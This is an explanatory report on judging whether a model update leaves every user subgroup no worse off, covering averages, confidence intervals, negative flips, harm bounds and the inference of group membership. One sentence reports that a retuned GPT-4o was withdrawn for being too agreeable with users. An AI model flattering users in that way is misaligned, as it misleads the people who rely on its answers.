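# Testing whether a model update is a Pareto improvement across user subgroups

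## Why a better average can hide a worse model for some users

A model update replaces the AI model in a product people already use with a different model or another version of the same one. Developers usually judge an update by running both models on a set of test questions and comparing their average scores. The average can rise while the product gets worse for some groups of users, so it can't establish that the update is a Pareto improvement. In economics, that term means a change that leaves at least one group better off and none worse off.

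Suppose 90% of a chatbot's users are in group A and 10% are in group B. The current model answers 80% of A's questions and 70% of B's questions correctly, while the proposed replacement answers 83% of A's and 62% of B's correctly. Average accuracy, weighted by group size, rises from 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 70 = 79% to 0.9 × 83 + 0.1 × 62 = 80.9%. The developer can truthfully report a gain of almost two percentage points, even though accuracy for group B falls by eight.

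A's 3-point gain adds 2.7 points to the average, and B's 8-point loss subtracts only 0.8. B's accuracy could fall from 70% to 43% before the gain in the average disappeared. If B were 1% of users, the new model could get all of B's questions wrong and still have a higher average than the old one.

In practice the weights depend on what is in the test data, which may not match the users at all. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 136,000 votes from LMArena, a public leaderboard where people see answers from two models side by side and pick the better one. Prompts about programming and software made up about 30% of the data. The model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, yet three of them were in the top five for data processing and analysis. Someone who mostly wants help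 with spreadsheets would choose badly by using the overall ranking. The leaderboard compares rival models on kinds of prompt, rather than an old model with its replacement for groups of people, but the averaging problem is the same.

### What counts as an update

The most visible kind of update is a new model with a new name, usually from a new training run. NDTV reported that OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT in May 2026, replacing GPT-5.3 Instant. heise online's *OpenAI improves the ChatGPT that almost everyone uses* reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by then, so 1% of them would be about nine million people.

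A developer can also train an existing model a little further and keep its name. Later in May OpenAI retuned GPT-5.5 Instant to give fewer long or bullet-heavy answers, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and the same update removed the model's canvas feature, which was used for writing and coding. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a retuned version of an earlier model, GPT-4o, because the update had made it too agreeable.

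Compression makes a model cheaper to run. Quantization stores the model's internal numbers less precisely, pruning deletes some of them, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists quantization and distillation among the ordinary changes to deployed language models, along with further training and changes to the system prompt (the instructions a provider places at the start of every conversation).

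Other updates change the system around the model rather than the model itself. A stricter safety filter affects only people whose messages trigger it, and a change to the rules that decide which model answers each message affects only people whose messages are rerouted. In 2025 OpenAI began sending the parts of ChatGPT conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, and in October it redirected them to a newly retrained GPT-5 Instant. Any effect on people in distress, good or bad, would barely change an average over all conversations.

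Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, shows how confusing such changes can get. In March and April 2026 users complained that it had become worse, although the model names were the same. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three separate changes:

- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. It announced this one in the product.
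- On 26 March it shipped a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had sat idle for more than an hour.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt the quality of the code.

Each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule. A user who never left a session idle for an hour would not have experienced the second problem. Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop from the instruction about length. The company had fixed or reversed all three changes by 20 April.

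Anthropic explained what had happened, but providers also change models silently behind a fixed name, and outsiders have only recently had a cheap way to detect this. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is an address within a provider's interface, or API, where a customer's software sends requests for a particular model. The researchers sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token (a word or piece of a word) in reply, along with the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, but a lasting shift suggests that something has changed.

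Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, at 7 of the 10 providers and none at OpenAI. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download their internal numbers. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a shift in probabilities doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse for anybody. The researchers also had no confirmed list of changes to check their results against. When they asked two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, about earlier suspected changes, both declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

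Changes between model versions can be large. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of the drop to the June version responding less well to prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task over the same period.

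### Why users often cannot keep the old model

An update that hurts group B matters much more because B usually can't stay on the old model, or can't for long. NDTV noted that when GPT-5.5 Instant became the default, only paying subscribers could keep using its predecessor, and only for three months. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing conversations continued on their successors.

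GPT-4o had the most public retirement. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that it would shut the model down when GPT-5 was released. Users protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers (Fortune, 2026). In January 2026 the company announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It acknowledged that some subscribers preferred the model's warmth and conversational style and had used it for creative work, but only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that may well be several hundred thousand people. Because nearly everyone else had switched to other models, these users were losing one they had actively chosen.

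Businesses that use models through an API get more warning. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail. It lists having to migrate as a downside for users who value a specific model. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give only two weeks for previews, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI will remove GPT-5 from its API on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its release.

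People who use a model through another company's product also depend on that company's timetable for dropping it. GitHub (2026) set 1 September 2026 as the date for dropping Claude Opus 4.6 from Copilot, its programming assistant, although Anthropic will keep the model running until at least February 2027.

OpenAI sensibly advises API customers to run representative requests through both models before they switch. A business with varied customers could also compare the models separately for each kind of customer. An individual ChatGPT user has no comparable way to test the replacement in advance.

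### Disaggregated evaluation

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a model's performance for each group separately instead of as one average. The practice is older than modern AI. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration began to require clinical trial results broken down by age, race and gender, after drugs tested only on men had led to overdoses in women.

Two papers did much to set out how machine learning models should be evaluated by subgroup. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a model card, a short document giving its intended uses and test results. The card would report results for single groups, such as women or older people, and for combinations of them, such as older women, with confidence intervals where possible. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues,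 2021) worked through the choices involved in such an evaluation, from who runs it to where the data come from. It uses an extreme case to show why these evaluations are needed. If a test set has 90 examples from one group and 10 from another, a system that gets all of the 90 right and all of the 10 wrong has an overall accuracy of 90%.

Like most work in this tradition, they focus on the gap between groups under a single model. With an update, the question is instead whether each group does better or worse than it did before. The same update can look good on one of these comparisons and bad on the other. In the table, A is again 90% of users and B is 10%.

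| Update | Group A | Group B | Average | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opening example | 80% → 83% | 70% → 62% | 79% → 80.9% | 10 → 21 points |
| Both groups gain | 80% → 90% | 70% → 75% | 79% → 88.5% | 10 → 15 points |
| Both groups lose | 80% → 72% | 70% → 69% | 79% → 71.7% | 10 → 3 points |

Someone looking only at the gap would object to the second update, even though it helps everyone, and welcome the third, which helps no one. Gaps matter for other reasons, but they don't show whether an update left a group worse off.

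Early comparisons of old and new models within groups exist but are rare. One of the sample model cards from Mitchell and colleagues covers a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity, and it compares versions 1 and 5 on comments that mention various identity terms. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 performed much more evenly. The groups are kinds of comment, so the results reflect the people who wrote them only indirectly. *Basics of Disaggregated Analysis*, a guide to the model comparison tool Responsible AI Tracker, explains that an update meant to raise overall accuracy can introduce failures for some groups. The tool therefore lets developers follow the same group from one model to the next.

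### The statistics in plain words

The opening example used exact scores, but real scores are estimates from a limited number of questions. Barocas and colleagues warn that comparing estimates alone can mislead. Suppose the developer draws 1,000 questions at random from real traffic. About 900 will come from A and 100 from B. Another draw would give somewhat different questions and scores. This random variation is called sampling error.

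The standard error measures the typical size of the sampling error. For a share of correct answers *p* on *n* questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This gives 1.3 percentage points for A, at 80% correct on 900 questions, and 4.6 points for B, at 70% correct on 100 questions. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, and intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95% of samples. B's interval under the old model is therefore roughly 61% to 79%, so a score 8 points lower would still fall inside it. More questions would narrow the interval, but they would not correct the error that arises if the test questions differ systematically from what users in B ask.

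To decide whether a difference is more than luck, statisticians start from a null hypothesis, a default assumption that the data may contradict. For B it could be that the two models are equally good, while Chauvin and colleagues assume that an endpoint has not changed. In their basic test, they pool the readings from before and after and shuffle them into two random halves many times. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles in which the two halves differ at least as much as the real ones did. If it falls below a threshold fixed beforehand, often 5%, they reject the null hypothesis and conclude that the endpoint has changed.

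The test can fail in two ways. It can give a false alarm, which means rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. With a 5% threshold, this happens in about 5% of the cases where nothing has changed. It can also miss a real difference. The test's power is the probability that it detects a difference when one exists.

Power depends on how the developer uses the questions as well as how many there are. Suppose the old model scores 70% on 100 questions from B and the new model scores 62% on a different 100. The estimated loss is 8 points with a standard error of 6.7, so the interval runs from a 21-point loss to a 5-point gain. In a paired comparison, both models answer the same 100 questions, and the developer analyses the difference on each one. Suppose both models get the same 60 right and the same 28 wrong, only the old model gets another 10 right, and only the new model gets the remaining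 2 right. The scores are still 70% and 62%. But hard questions tend to lower both scores, so luck in the choice of questions largely cancels out, and the standard error falls to 3.4 points. The interval now runs from a loss of about 15 points to a loss of about 1.

If the two models answered separate sets of questions, a test at the 5% threshold would detect a true 8-point loss for B only about 22% of the time. Pairing their answers to the same questions raises that to about 65% if the models disagree as often as they do here. The developer would still find no statistically significant loss for B about one time in three.

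## What it means for an update to leave no group worse off

The group gain is the new model's performance for a group minus the old model's performance for the same group. In the opening example, it is +3 points for A and −8 for B. Performance can be any score where higher is better. For measures where lower is better, such as error rates, waiting times and prices, the group gain is the old value minus the new one, so a positive gain always means an improvement for the group.

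Write U_old(g) for the old model's average performance over everything that group g would send it, and U_new(g) for the new model's. The group gain is then Δ(g) = U_new(g) − U_old(g), and the idea of leaving no group worse off has four versions:

- No group worse off: Δ(g) ≥ 0 for every group. An update that changes nothing qualifies.
- Pareto improvement in its usual, weak form: Δ(g) ≥ 0 for every group, and Δ(g) > 0 for at least one.
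- Strict Pareto improvement: Δ(g) > 0 for every group.
- Pareto improvement with a margin δ: Δ(g) ≥ −δ for every group, and Δ(g) > 0 for at least one. The margin is the largest loss that the developer will treat as no loss.

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, adopt the weak form, and their results show why a margin is useful. They train reward models, which predict which of two answers a user will prefer. On one dataset, their method raised accuracy for users with minority preferences from 31.47% with a standard reward model to 74.47%. Accuracy for the majority fell from 78.76% to 78.72%, which they describe as "essentially preserved". Under their own definition, that drop means the new model is not a Pareto improvement on the standard one. Hardly anyone would mind losing 0.04 percentage points, but fixing δ beforehand prevents a developer from seeing the results and then calling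 a much larger loss negligible.

Whether an update passes also depends on which model counts as the old one. Compared with a different baseline, the personalized method it builds on, the same new model raises the majority's accuracy from 78.40% to 78.72% and passes. For an update, the natural baseline is the model people are using now.

Losses inside the margin can add up. Under a margin of one point, four updates can each lower a group's score by 0.9 points and still pass, leaving the group 3.6 points down. Without a margin this can't happen, since gains of zero or more never sum to a loss. A developer could catch the drift by also comparing each new model with the one from a year earlier. A one-point loss also affects some groups more than others, since it doubles the errors of a group whose error rate was 1% but barely changes the experience of a group whose error rate was 40%.

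### The minimum group gain

Most of these questions can be answered from the smallest gain of any group. If that gain is zero or more, no group is worse off. If it is above zero, the update is a strict Pareto improvement. If it is at least −δ, no group has lost more than the margin δ.

Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, introduced this quantity for a different comparison. They studied models that use personal attributes such as sex or HIV status, and asked whether every group that hands over such data gets more accurate predictions in return. Their "benefit of personalization" is

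min over g of [R(h₀, g) − R(hₚ, g)],

where R is the error rate for group g, h₀ is a generic model that ignores the attributes and hₚ is a personalized model that uses them.

The formula needs only two models and a way to score both on the same group, so the old model can take the place of h₀ and the new one the place of hₚ. The score doesn't have to be an error rate. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) applies the definition to continuous measures, such as the squared error of a numerical prediction. If anything, the requirement suits updates better than personalization. A patient who gains nothing by disclosing an attribute may be able to withhold it and use the generic model, whereas most users can't keep the old version of a product.

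Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate the measure with the UCI Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained one model without sex, race and immigration status as inputs and one with them, then compared the two on 24,720 people whose records were not used in training.

| Group | People | Generic model's error | Personalized model's error | Group gain (points) |
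|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men, non-resident | 14,939 | 21.5% | 21.1% | +0.4 |
| White women, non-resident | 5,072 | 14.7% | 15.0% | −0.3 |
| Non-white men, non-resident* | 1,292 | 20.2% | 20.7% | −0.5 |
| White men, resident | 1,158 | 22.1% | 19.3% | +2.8 |
| Non-white women, non-resident* | 945 | 10.3% | 10.7% | −0.4 |
| Non-white men, resident | 667 | 21.6% | 24.4% | −2.8 |
| White women, resident | 399 | 15.3% | 16.0% | −0.8 |
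| Non-white women, resident | 248 | 19.4% | 20.6% | −1.2 |
| Everyone | 24,720 | 19.5% | 19.3% | +0.2 |

(The published table prints "white" on the two rows marked with an asterisk. This is evidently a misprint, since two groups would otherwise appear twice and two not at all.)

The personalized model lowers the overall error rate but does worse on six of the eight groups. It makes about 92 fewer mistakes on the two groups of white men and about 50 more on everyone else. The minimum group gain is −2.8 points, for non-white male residents, or about 19 extra mistakes among 667 people.

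The minimum gain depends on how finely one divides people. With only two groups, men gain about 0.4 points and women lose about 0.4, so the minimum is −0.4, and the smaller group with the largest loss is counted among the men, who gain on average. A combined group's gain is a weighted average of its parts' gains, so splitting a group can lower the minimum but never raise it.

Whether a group appears worse off also depends on the sample. On the training data, only four of the eight groups lost, and non-white female residents gained 1.1 points. Their 1.2-point loss in the table amounts to three people out of 248. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the size of a dataset limits how many groups can be checked with it.

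Even when measured perfectly, the minimum group gain does not show whether both models serve a group badly. If the old and new models each answer 30% of a group's questions correctly, the group's gain is zero and the update passes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore offer their measure as a complement to fairness measures that compare groups.

### Averages, gaps and worst-group scores

The average can rise even when a group loses, as the Adult data show. A Pareto improvement must raise the average if the groups cover all users and keep the same shares, because the change in the average is then the weighted average of the group gains.

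Each group's share of users does change, though. Suppose accuracy rises from 80% to 82% for A and from 60% to 62% for B, while B grows from 10% to 30% of users. Average accuracy falls from 78% to 76% even though both groups gained. A developer who compared this month's satisfaction scores with last month's could withdraw an update that had helped both groups.

Leaving no group worse off also differs from equalizing performance across groups. The gap between groups can grow while both gain, as the earlier table showed. It can also close without making anyone better off, as when A drops from 80% to 70% while B stays at 70%. Philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that levelling down is justifiable only for people who value equality above everything else, or where it brings indirect benefits later.

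Common measures of inequality can favour levelling down. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) gives an example in which one decision imposes losses of 1 and 2 units on two people, and another imposes a loss of 3 units on each. The Gini index, which is zero under perfect equality, is 1/6 for the first decision and 0 for the second. Minimising the index would therefore mean choosing the second decision, which is worse for both people.

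Whether parity or the absence of loss matters more depends on the use. Monteiro Paes and colleagues think parity is appropriate for lending and hiring, but less so for medicine, where the guiding principles are to help patients and not to harm them. One plausible reason is that applicants compete for jobs, while no patient benefits from another's worse diagnosis. A general chatbot has uses of both kinds. Better answers to A's tax questions don't hurt B. Better help with A's job applications might, even if B's applications also improve a little, and measuring each group's gains wouldn't capture that loss.

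Developers who want to protect the weakest group often try to raise the lowest group score. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) calls this aim Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, and distinguishes it from maximising the smallest gain over a baseline, which it calls egalitarian. A strict Pareto improvement always raises the lowest score, and a weak one never lowers it. But an update can also raise the lowest score while lowering another group's.

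Zhao and colleagues produced an example of this with a reward model that was 70.33% accurate for minority users and 89.29% accurate for the majority. After they trained it further on minority data alone, its accuracy rose to 86.67% for the minority and fell to 74.47% for the majority. The lowest group score therefore rose by four points and the gap shrank from 19 points to 12, even though accuracy fell by almost 15 points for the majority, who made up 85% of users.

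In that case the majority had become the worst-served group. Even someone who cares only about the worst off must therefore say whether they mean the people worst off before the change or after it. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) tested ways to divide a fixed preference-collection budget among simulated users. Compared with a neutral setting, one that favoured the 10% who started worst off raised their score by 3.3% to 3.8% but lowered the score of those who ended up worst off by 0.2% to 0.6%.

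Other ways of protecting the worst case can also leave a group worse off. Han and colleagues predicted the incomes of workers in North Dakota from their ages, starting from a baseline that predicts the mean for everyone. One established method minimises the largest regret, where a group's regret is how far the model falls short of the best model for that group. This method took non-white workers 82% of the way from the baseline to their best model, but gave white workers worse predictions than the baseline did. Maximising the smallest proportional gain took both groups 57% of the way.

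Maximising the smallest gain can't leave a group below the baseline, because keeping the baseline is always an option and gives every group a gain of zero. Likewise, if a developer includes the old model among several candidates and picks the one with the highest minimum group gain, no group loses, provided the measurements are right. Whether gains are counted in points or as a share of what is achievable may change which candidate the developer picks, but not whether a gain is above or below zero.

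### Harm to individuals inside a group

If groups were split until each contained one person, the requirement would be that no one is worse off. Group-level gains are far from enough to establish this.

Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 questions from one group. The new model gets 80 questions right that the old one got wrong, and gets 60 wrong that the old one got right. Each of those 60 is called a negative flip. If the old model scored 70%, the new one scores 72%.

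Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied negative flips in image classifiers. Avoiding every flip looks infeasible in practice, because two copies of the same network, trained from different random starting values, had the same accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the images. They calculate the negative flip rate as a share of all cases, so the 60 flips in the example give 60/1,000, or 6%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases that the old model got right, which gives 60/700, or 8.6%. Published rates should therefore be compared only after checking which denominator each one uses.

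Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an answer can flip even when the model hasn't changed. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put the same 2,000 questions to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 ten times each, and compared the results with a single run in which the models always chose the most likely word. The repeated runs showed a reliable change on 425 questions, of which the single run missed 179. The single run showed 329 changes, of which 83 were not reliable. For a model with random outputs, it makes more sense to look for a fall in the probability of a correct answer than for a single flipped answer.

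A negative flip also doesn't necessarily leave a user worse off overall. Suppose the 1,000 questions come from 100 users who ask ten each. The 60 negative flips could all fall on six users, who go from ten correct answers to none. Alternatively, 60 users could have one negative and one positive flip each, with the other 20 positive flips going to 20 other users, so that no user ends up with fewer correct answers. The group gain is 2 points in both cases, and the number of flips is the same.

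A developer can run both models on the same test questions and count the gains and losses. In live use, each person normally gets only one model, so no one observes how that person would have fared with the other. A/B tests therefore can't show directly whether an update made some users worse off. In these tests, a company randomly assigns users to two versions and compares an outcome such as the share who renew their subscriptions. If 70% renew with the old model and 72% with the new one, the update may have led an extra 2% of users to renew and lost nobody, or it may have led many more to renew while causing others to leave.

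Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, worked out what such data can still reveal about the fraction negatively affected, meaning the share of people who would have had a good outcome with the old model and have a bad one with the new. Let p_old and p_new be the shares with good outcomes under each model. From these averages alone, the fraction must lie between

max(0, p_old − p_new) and min(p_old, 1 − p_new).

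The lower limit holds because if the success rate falls from 70% to 62%, at least 8% of people must have been harmed. The upper limit holds because everyone harmed would do well with the old model and badly with the new one, so the share harmed can't exceed the share in either group. In the subscription example, the limits are 0% and 28%. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits these basic limits to Gadbury and colleagues in 2004.

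Adding more users would not narrow that range, because it remains even when the two averages are known exactly. Kallus proves that experiments can determine the exact fraction only when, for practically every kind of person, the outcome under one of the models is certain.

Information about the users can narrow the bounds if we compute them for each kind of user and then average them. Suppose half of the subscribers are students, whose renewal rate falls from 98% to 90%, while the rate for everyone else rises from 42% to 54%. The overall rates are still 70% and 72%. But the update harms between 8% and 10% of students and between 0% and 42% of the others, so the overall range narrows to between 4% and 26%. The company can now tell that the update harmed at least 4% of its users, which it could not tell from the overall rates alone.

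The lower bound is the sum of the average losses in the subgroups that lose, weighted by subgroup size. If no subgroup loses on average, this bound is zero, and the update may have harmed nobody. But the upper bound may still be large, so a Pareto improvement across groups can still do a great deal of harm to individuals.

Kallus applied the method to a French experiment on job counselling for unemployed people. On average, switching from private to public counselling slightly raised people's chance of finding work within six months. The lower bound on harm was zero when the analysis ignored participants' characteristics. When it included them, the bound was above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so the switch must have harmed some people. The method can't identify them. Kallus suggests looking first at the kinds of people whose average outcome got worse, which again requires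 estimating gains by group.

### Several measures at once

A new model can be more accurate but slower, more expensive or more likely to refuse harmless requests. Han and colleagues point out that the mathematics for comparing groups works equally well for comparing measures. An evaluator can therefore compute the update's gain for every combination of group and measure and require that none is negative. Eight groups and four measures give 32 conditions.

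Each measure has to be tested separately. Cornelis and colleagues prove that accuracy can stay the same for every group while the quality of a model's explanations improves for some groups and gets worse for others. They also compare a generic and a personalized model that predict whether a patient will stay in intensive care for more than three days. Besides accuracy, they test whether the prediction stays the same when the model sees only the features that an explanation method picks out as most important (sufficiency), and whether it changes when those features are removed.

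All four groups of patients gained on sufficiency. Both non-white groups lost accuracy, by 2.2 points among those aged 18 to 45 and by 0.3 points among older patients. Both older groups did worse on the removal test. Only younger white patients lost on none of these measures. The individual figures are uncertain, since Cornelis and colleagues calculate that no test could reliably confirm the 0.2-point gain they were looking for in this comparison. Even so, anyone who reported only sufficiency would have said that every group benefited.

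The alternative is to combine the measures into one score, which requires a judgement about how much each is worth. Suppose that for each of two groups, accuracy rises from 70% to 74% while the typical wait grows from four seconds to seven. If users would give up *w* points of accuracy to save one second, the net gain is 4 − 3*w* points. For students drafting essays, *w* might be 0.5, which gives a gain of 2.5 points. For call-centre staff with a customer on the line, it might be 2, which gives a loss of 2 points. A developer who set *w* at 1 for everyone would report a gain of one point for both groups, even though the update leaves the call-centre staff worse off.

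Combining scores can also hide who is harmed and how. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) describes a treatment that harms half the population directly and the other half through a side effect. In each person, the other route cancels out the harm, so the treatment leaves nobody worse off in total. A developer who knew only the total would miss both problems, and would not know that fixing either one would make half the population better off.

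A developer who uses a weighted score should be able to say whose priorities the weights reflect, and should set the weights before seeing the results, for the same reason that the margin should be set in advance. The score must also not count anything twice. If the test marks a refusal as a wrong answer, accuracy already includes refusals, and a separate penalty would count them again. If the developer keeps the measures separate instead, each needs a margin in its own units, such as one percentage point of accuracy or half a second of waiting.

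## How the groups are chosen, and how to find ones nobody listed

Whether an update counts as a Pareto improvement depends partly on how the developer divides users into groups. As the Adult data showed, dividing people more finely can reveal a larger loss. A developer can therefore choose broad groups to help an update pass, and a critic can keep splitting them until some group loses.

### Splitting and merging groups

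Suppose a group G consists of smaller groups g₁, …, gₖ that don't overlap, and that each gᵢ makes up the same share wᵢ of G under both models. Then

Δ(G) = Σ wᵢ U_new(gᵢ) − Σ wᵢ U_old(gᵢ) = Σ wᵢ Δ(gᵢ) ≥ min Δ(gᵢ).

So if every small group gains, G gains too, and if no small group loses more than the margin δ, G doesn't either. A developer who has checked every combination of language and age has also checked every language and every age group.

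A group can gain on average even when a subgroup within it loses. Suppose 75% of Spanish-speaking users ask about everyday matters and gain 4 points, while the other 25% ask about legal problems and lose 6. Spanish speakers as a whole gain 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 points.

Overlapping groups can't be averaged in this way, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work on representing differing human preferences. Suppose 100 younger women lose 2 points each, 100 older women gain 3 and 100 older men lose 2. Women gain half a point on average, and so do older people, but the 300 people in at least one of those groups lose a third of a point on average.

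The proof also assumes that each small group keeps its share. An earlier example showed an average falling while every group gained, because the group with the lower score had grown. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and it can also hide a loss. If an update makes answers worse for both beginners and experts, and beginners stop asking questions as a result, the average may rise because experts' questions are answered correctly more often than beginners' questions.

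Running both models on the same questions avoids this, because beginners then have the same weight in both averages. Someone still has to choose the weights, and the choice matters when some small groups improve and others get worse. If everyday and legal questions were equally common, the Spanish speakers above would lose 1 point instead of gaining 1.5.

### Which attributes to use

The law is an obvious place to start, but different laws protect different groups. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) lists the attributes protected by two US lending laws. Both laws cover race, colour, religion, national origin and sex. The Fair Housing Act also covers disability, family status and gender identity, whereas the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also covers age, marital status and receipt of public assistance. These lists respond to discrimination by people and institutions,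 and there's no particular reason to expect a model update to fail on the same groups.

Language and dialect are better choices in that respect because they change the model's input. Barocas and colleagues cite a study in which five commercial speech recognition systems made far more errors for Black speakers than for white ones. The researchers had both groups say the same words, so they could be fairly sure the problem lay in how the systems handled sound. Country can matter because it affects what people ask about or show to a model. Barocas and colleagues also cite a study in which six object recognition systems did worse on household objects from poorer countries.

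Age and disability often affect how people use a product. If a new model puts more of its answers in tables, most users may like the change, but blind users who rely on screen readers may find the answers harder to follow. A test that grades only correctness would show no change for either group.

The developer can often tell a user's expertise and type of task from the question itself, so grouping by these requires little other information about the user. But most people ask several kinds of question. If an update is worse at legal questions and better at everything else, people who ask some legal questions may still gain overall, while a few who ask about little else may be worse off. Grouping by task would show the decline on legal questions, but the developer has to group by person to find out who is worse off overall.

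### Finding out who belongs to a group

For attributes such as race, gender and disability, asking people is usually the most accurate method, but it means collecting sensitive data that could leak. The people who decline to answer may also differ from those who agree, and Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, note that health researchers have found that this biases estimates of disparities. US credit card and car loan companies have to show that they don't discriminate by race, but they generally can't require applicants to state it.

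The usual alternative is to guess people's groups from their names, and the guesses are least accurate for the people a subgroup test most needs to find. Pipal and colleagues cite a survey of 19,924 scholars in which the best tool misclassified the gender of 43% of Chinese women, and every tool misclassified all 139 nonbinary respondents. *Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Origin-Destination Data* (2022) compared guesses from first names with the genders transit riders gave in a survey. The guesses matched for 94% of riders overall, but for only about 87% of those with Black and Asian names.

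*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) argues that leaving out names that are hard to classify changes who is in the data and therefore the results. For example, when Pipal and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify North Carolina voters by race, it labelled only half of them. It labelled 89.3% of those correctly, but the voters it left out were disproportionately older Black voters. The real age gap between white and Black voters was 4.3 years, and Haiku's labels overstated it by 6.0 years.

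Guessing from what people write has similar problems. A message about being deaf may come from a deaf person's sister, and spelling mistakes may come from dyslexia or from haste. Guessing also harms privacy, because the developer ends up with a record of someone's supposed race or health that the person never agreed to share and can't easily correct.

Developers already have account data, such as billing country, subscription type and stated age. These data are limited, because people share accounts, travel and lie about their age, and few accounts record disability or expertise. Customers who gave an address to pay for a product may also object if the developer uses it to sort them into groups.

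The language of a message is the easiest label to get and reveals little that the user hasn't already shown, although a rare language combined with a location could identify someone. It works well for studying users of that language but is a poor stand-in for country or culture, and Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating the three as interchangeable. Many people, for example, write to chatbots in English as a second language. If an update handled their English worse, a developer who grouped users by language would see at most a small loss among English speakers overall.

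### How wrong labels hide a loss

In the report's opening example, group A gains 3 points and group B, 10% of users, loses 8. Suppose a tool labels 90% of the people in each group correctly. Out of 1,000 users, it labels as B 90 of the 100 people in B and 90 of the 900 in A. Half of the people labeled B are therefore in A, and the average measured change for that label is 0.5 × (−8) + 0.5 × 3 = −2.5 points, less than a third of B's true loss.

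The problem gets worse as B gets smaller. If B were 1% of users, the same tool would put eleven members of A in the group for every member of B, and the group would appear to gain about 2 points.

If the tool's mistakes are unrelated to how the update affects people, each measured gain is a weighted average of true group gains. Wrong labels can then hide a loss, but they can't produce one bigger than the largest real loss. Pipal and colleagues saw the same averaging effect when they compared groups under fixed conditions. White voters in their sample were 52.9 points less likely than Black voters to be registered Democrats. When the researchers used each tool's best guess as the voter's race, every tool understated this gap, by 36% to 65%.

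Mistakes in guessing people's group can exaggerate a difference instead if they are related to the outcome. Chen, Kallus and colleagues describe a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one with the same population. Race a makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and race b makes up 70% of the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. An investigator who guesses race from neighbourhood will find a gap of 100 points. A US regulator used guesses based on surnames and addresses in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a car loan company.

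The same thing could happen with an update. Suppose 70% of group B and 30% of group A use informal spelling, and the new model loses 10 points on informal spelling and nothing elsewhere. Overall, B loses 7 points and A loses 3. A developer who uses informal spelling to identify members of B will report that B loses 10 points and A loses none. It would be more accurate to call the group "people who use informal spelling", because the developer measured only spelling.

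Pipal and colleagues also tried BIRDiE, which uses the outcome itself to refine the probability that each person belongs to each race. Its estimate was within 1.2 points of the true gap. BIRDiE assumes that names are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and location. That assumption would fail for a chatbot that sees users' names and answers differently because of them. A developer could check any method by asking a sample of volunteers which groups they belong to, then comparing the method's estimates for those people with estimates based on their answers.

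### Why combinations of attributes matter

Each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, so *k* attributes give 2ᵏ. Ten attributes give 1,024 groups, and twenty give more than a million. If the developer also reports broader groups that leave some attributes unspecified, such as older women of any race, ten attributes give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups, including the group of everyone. By the merging result, checking the 1,024 smallest groups would cover all the others, but a test of 20,000 questions would have only about 20 for each.

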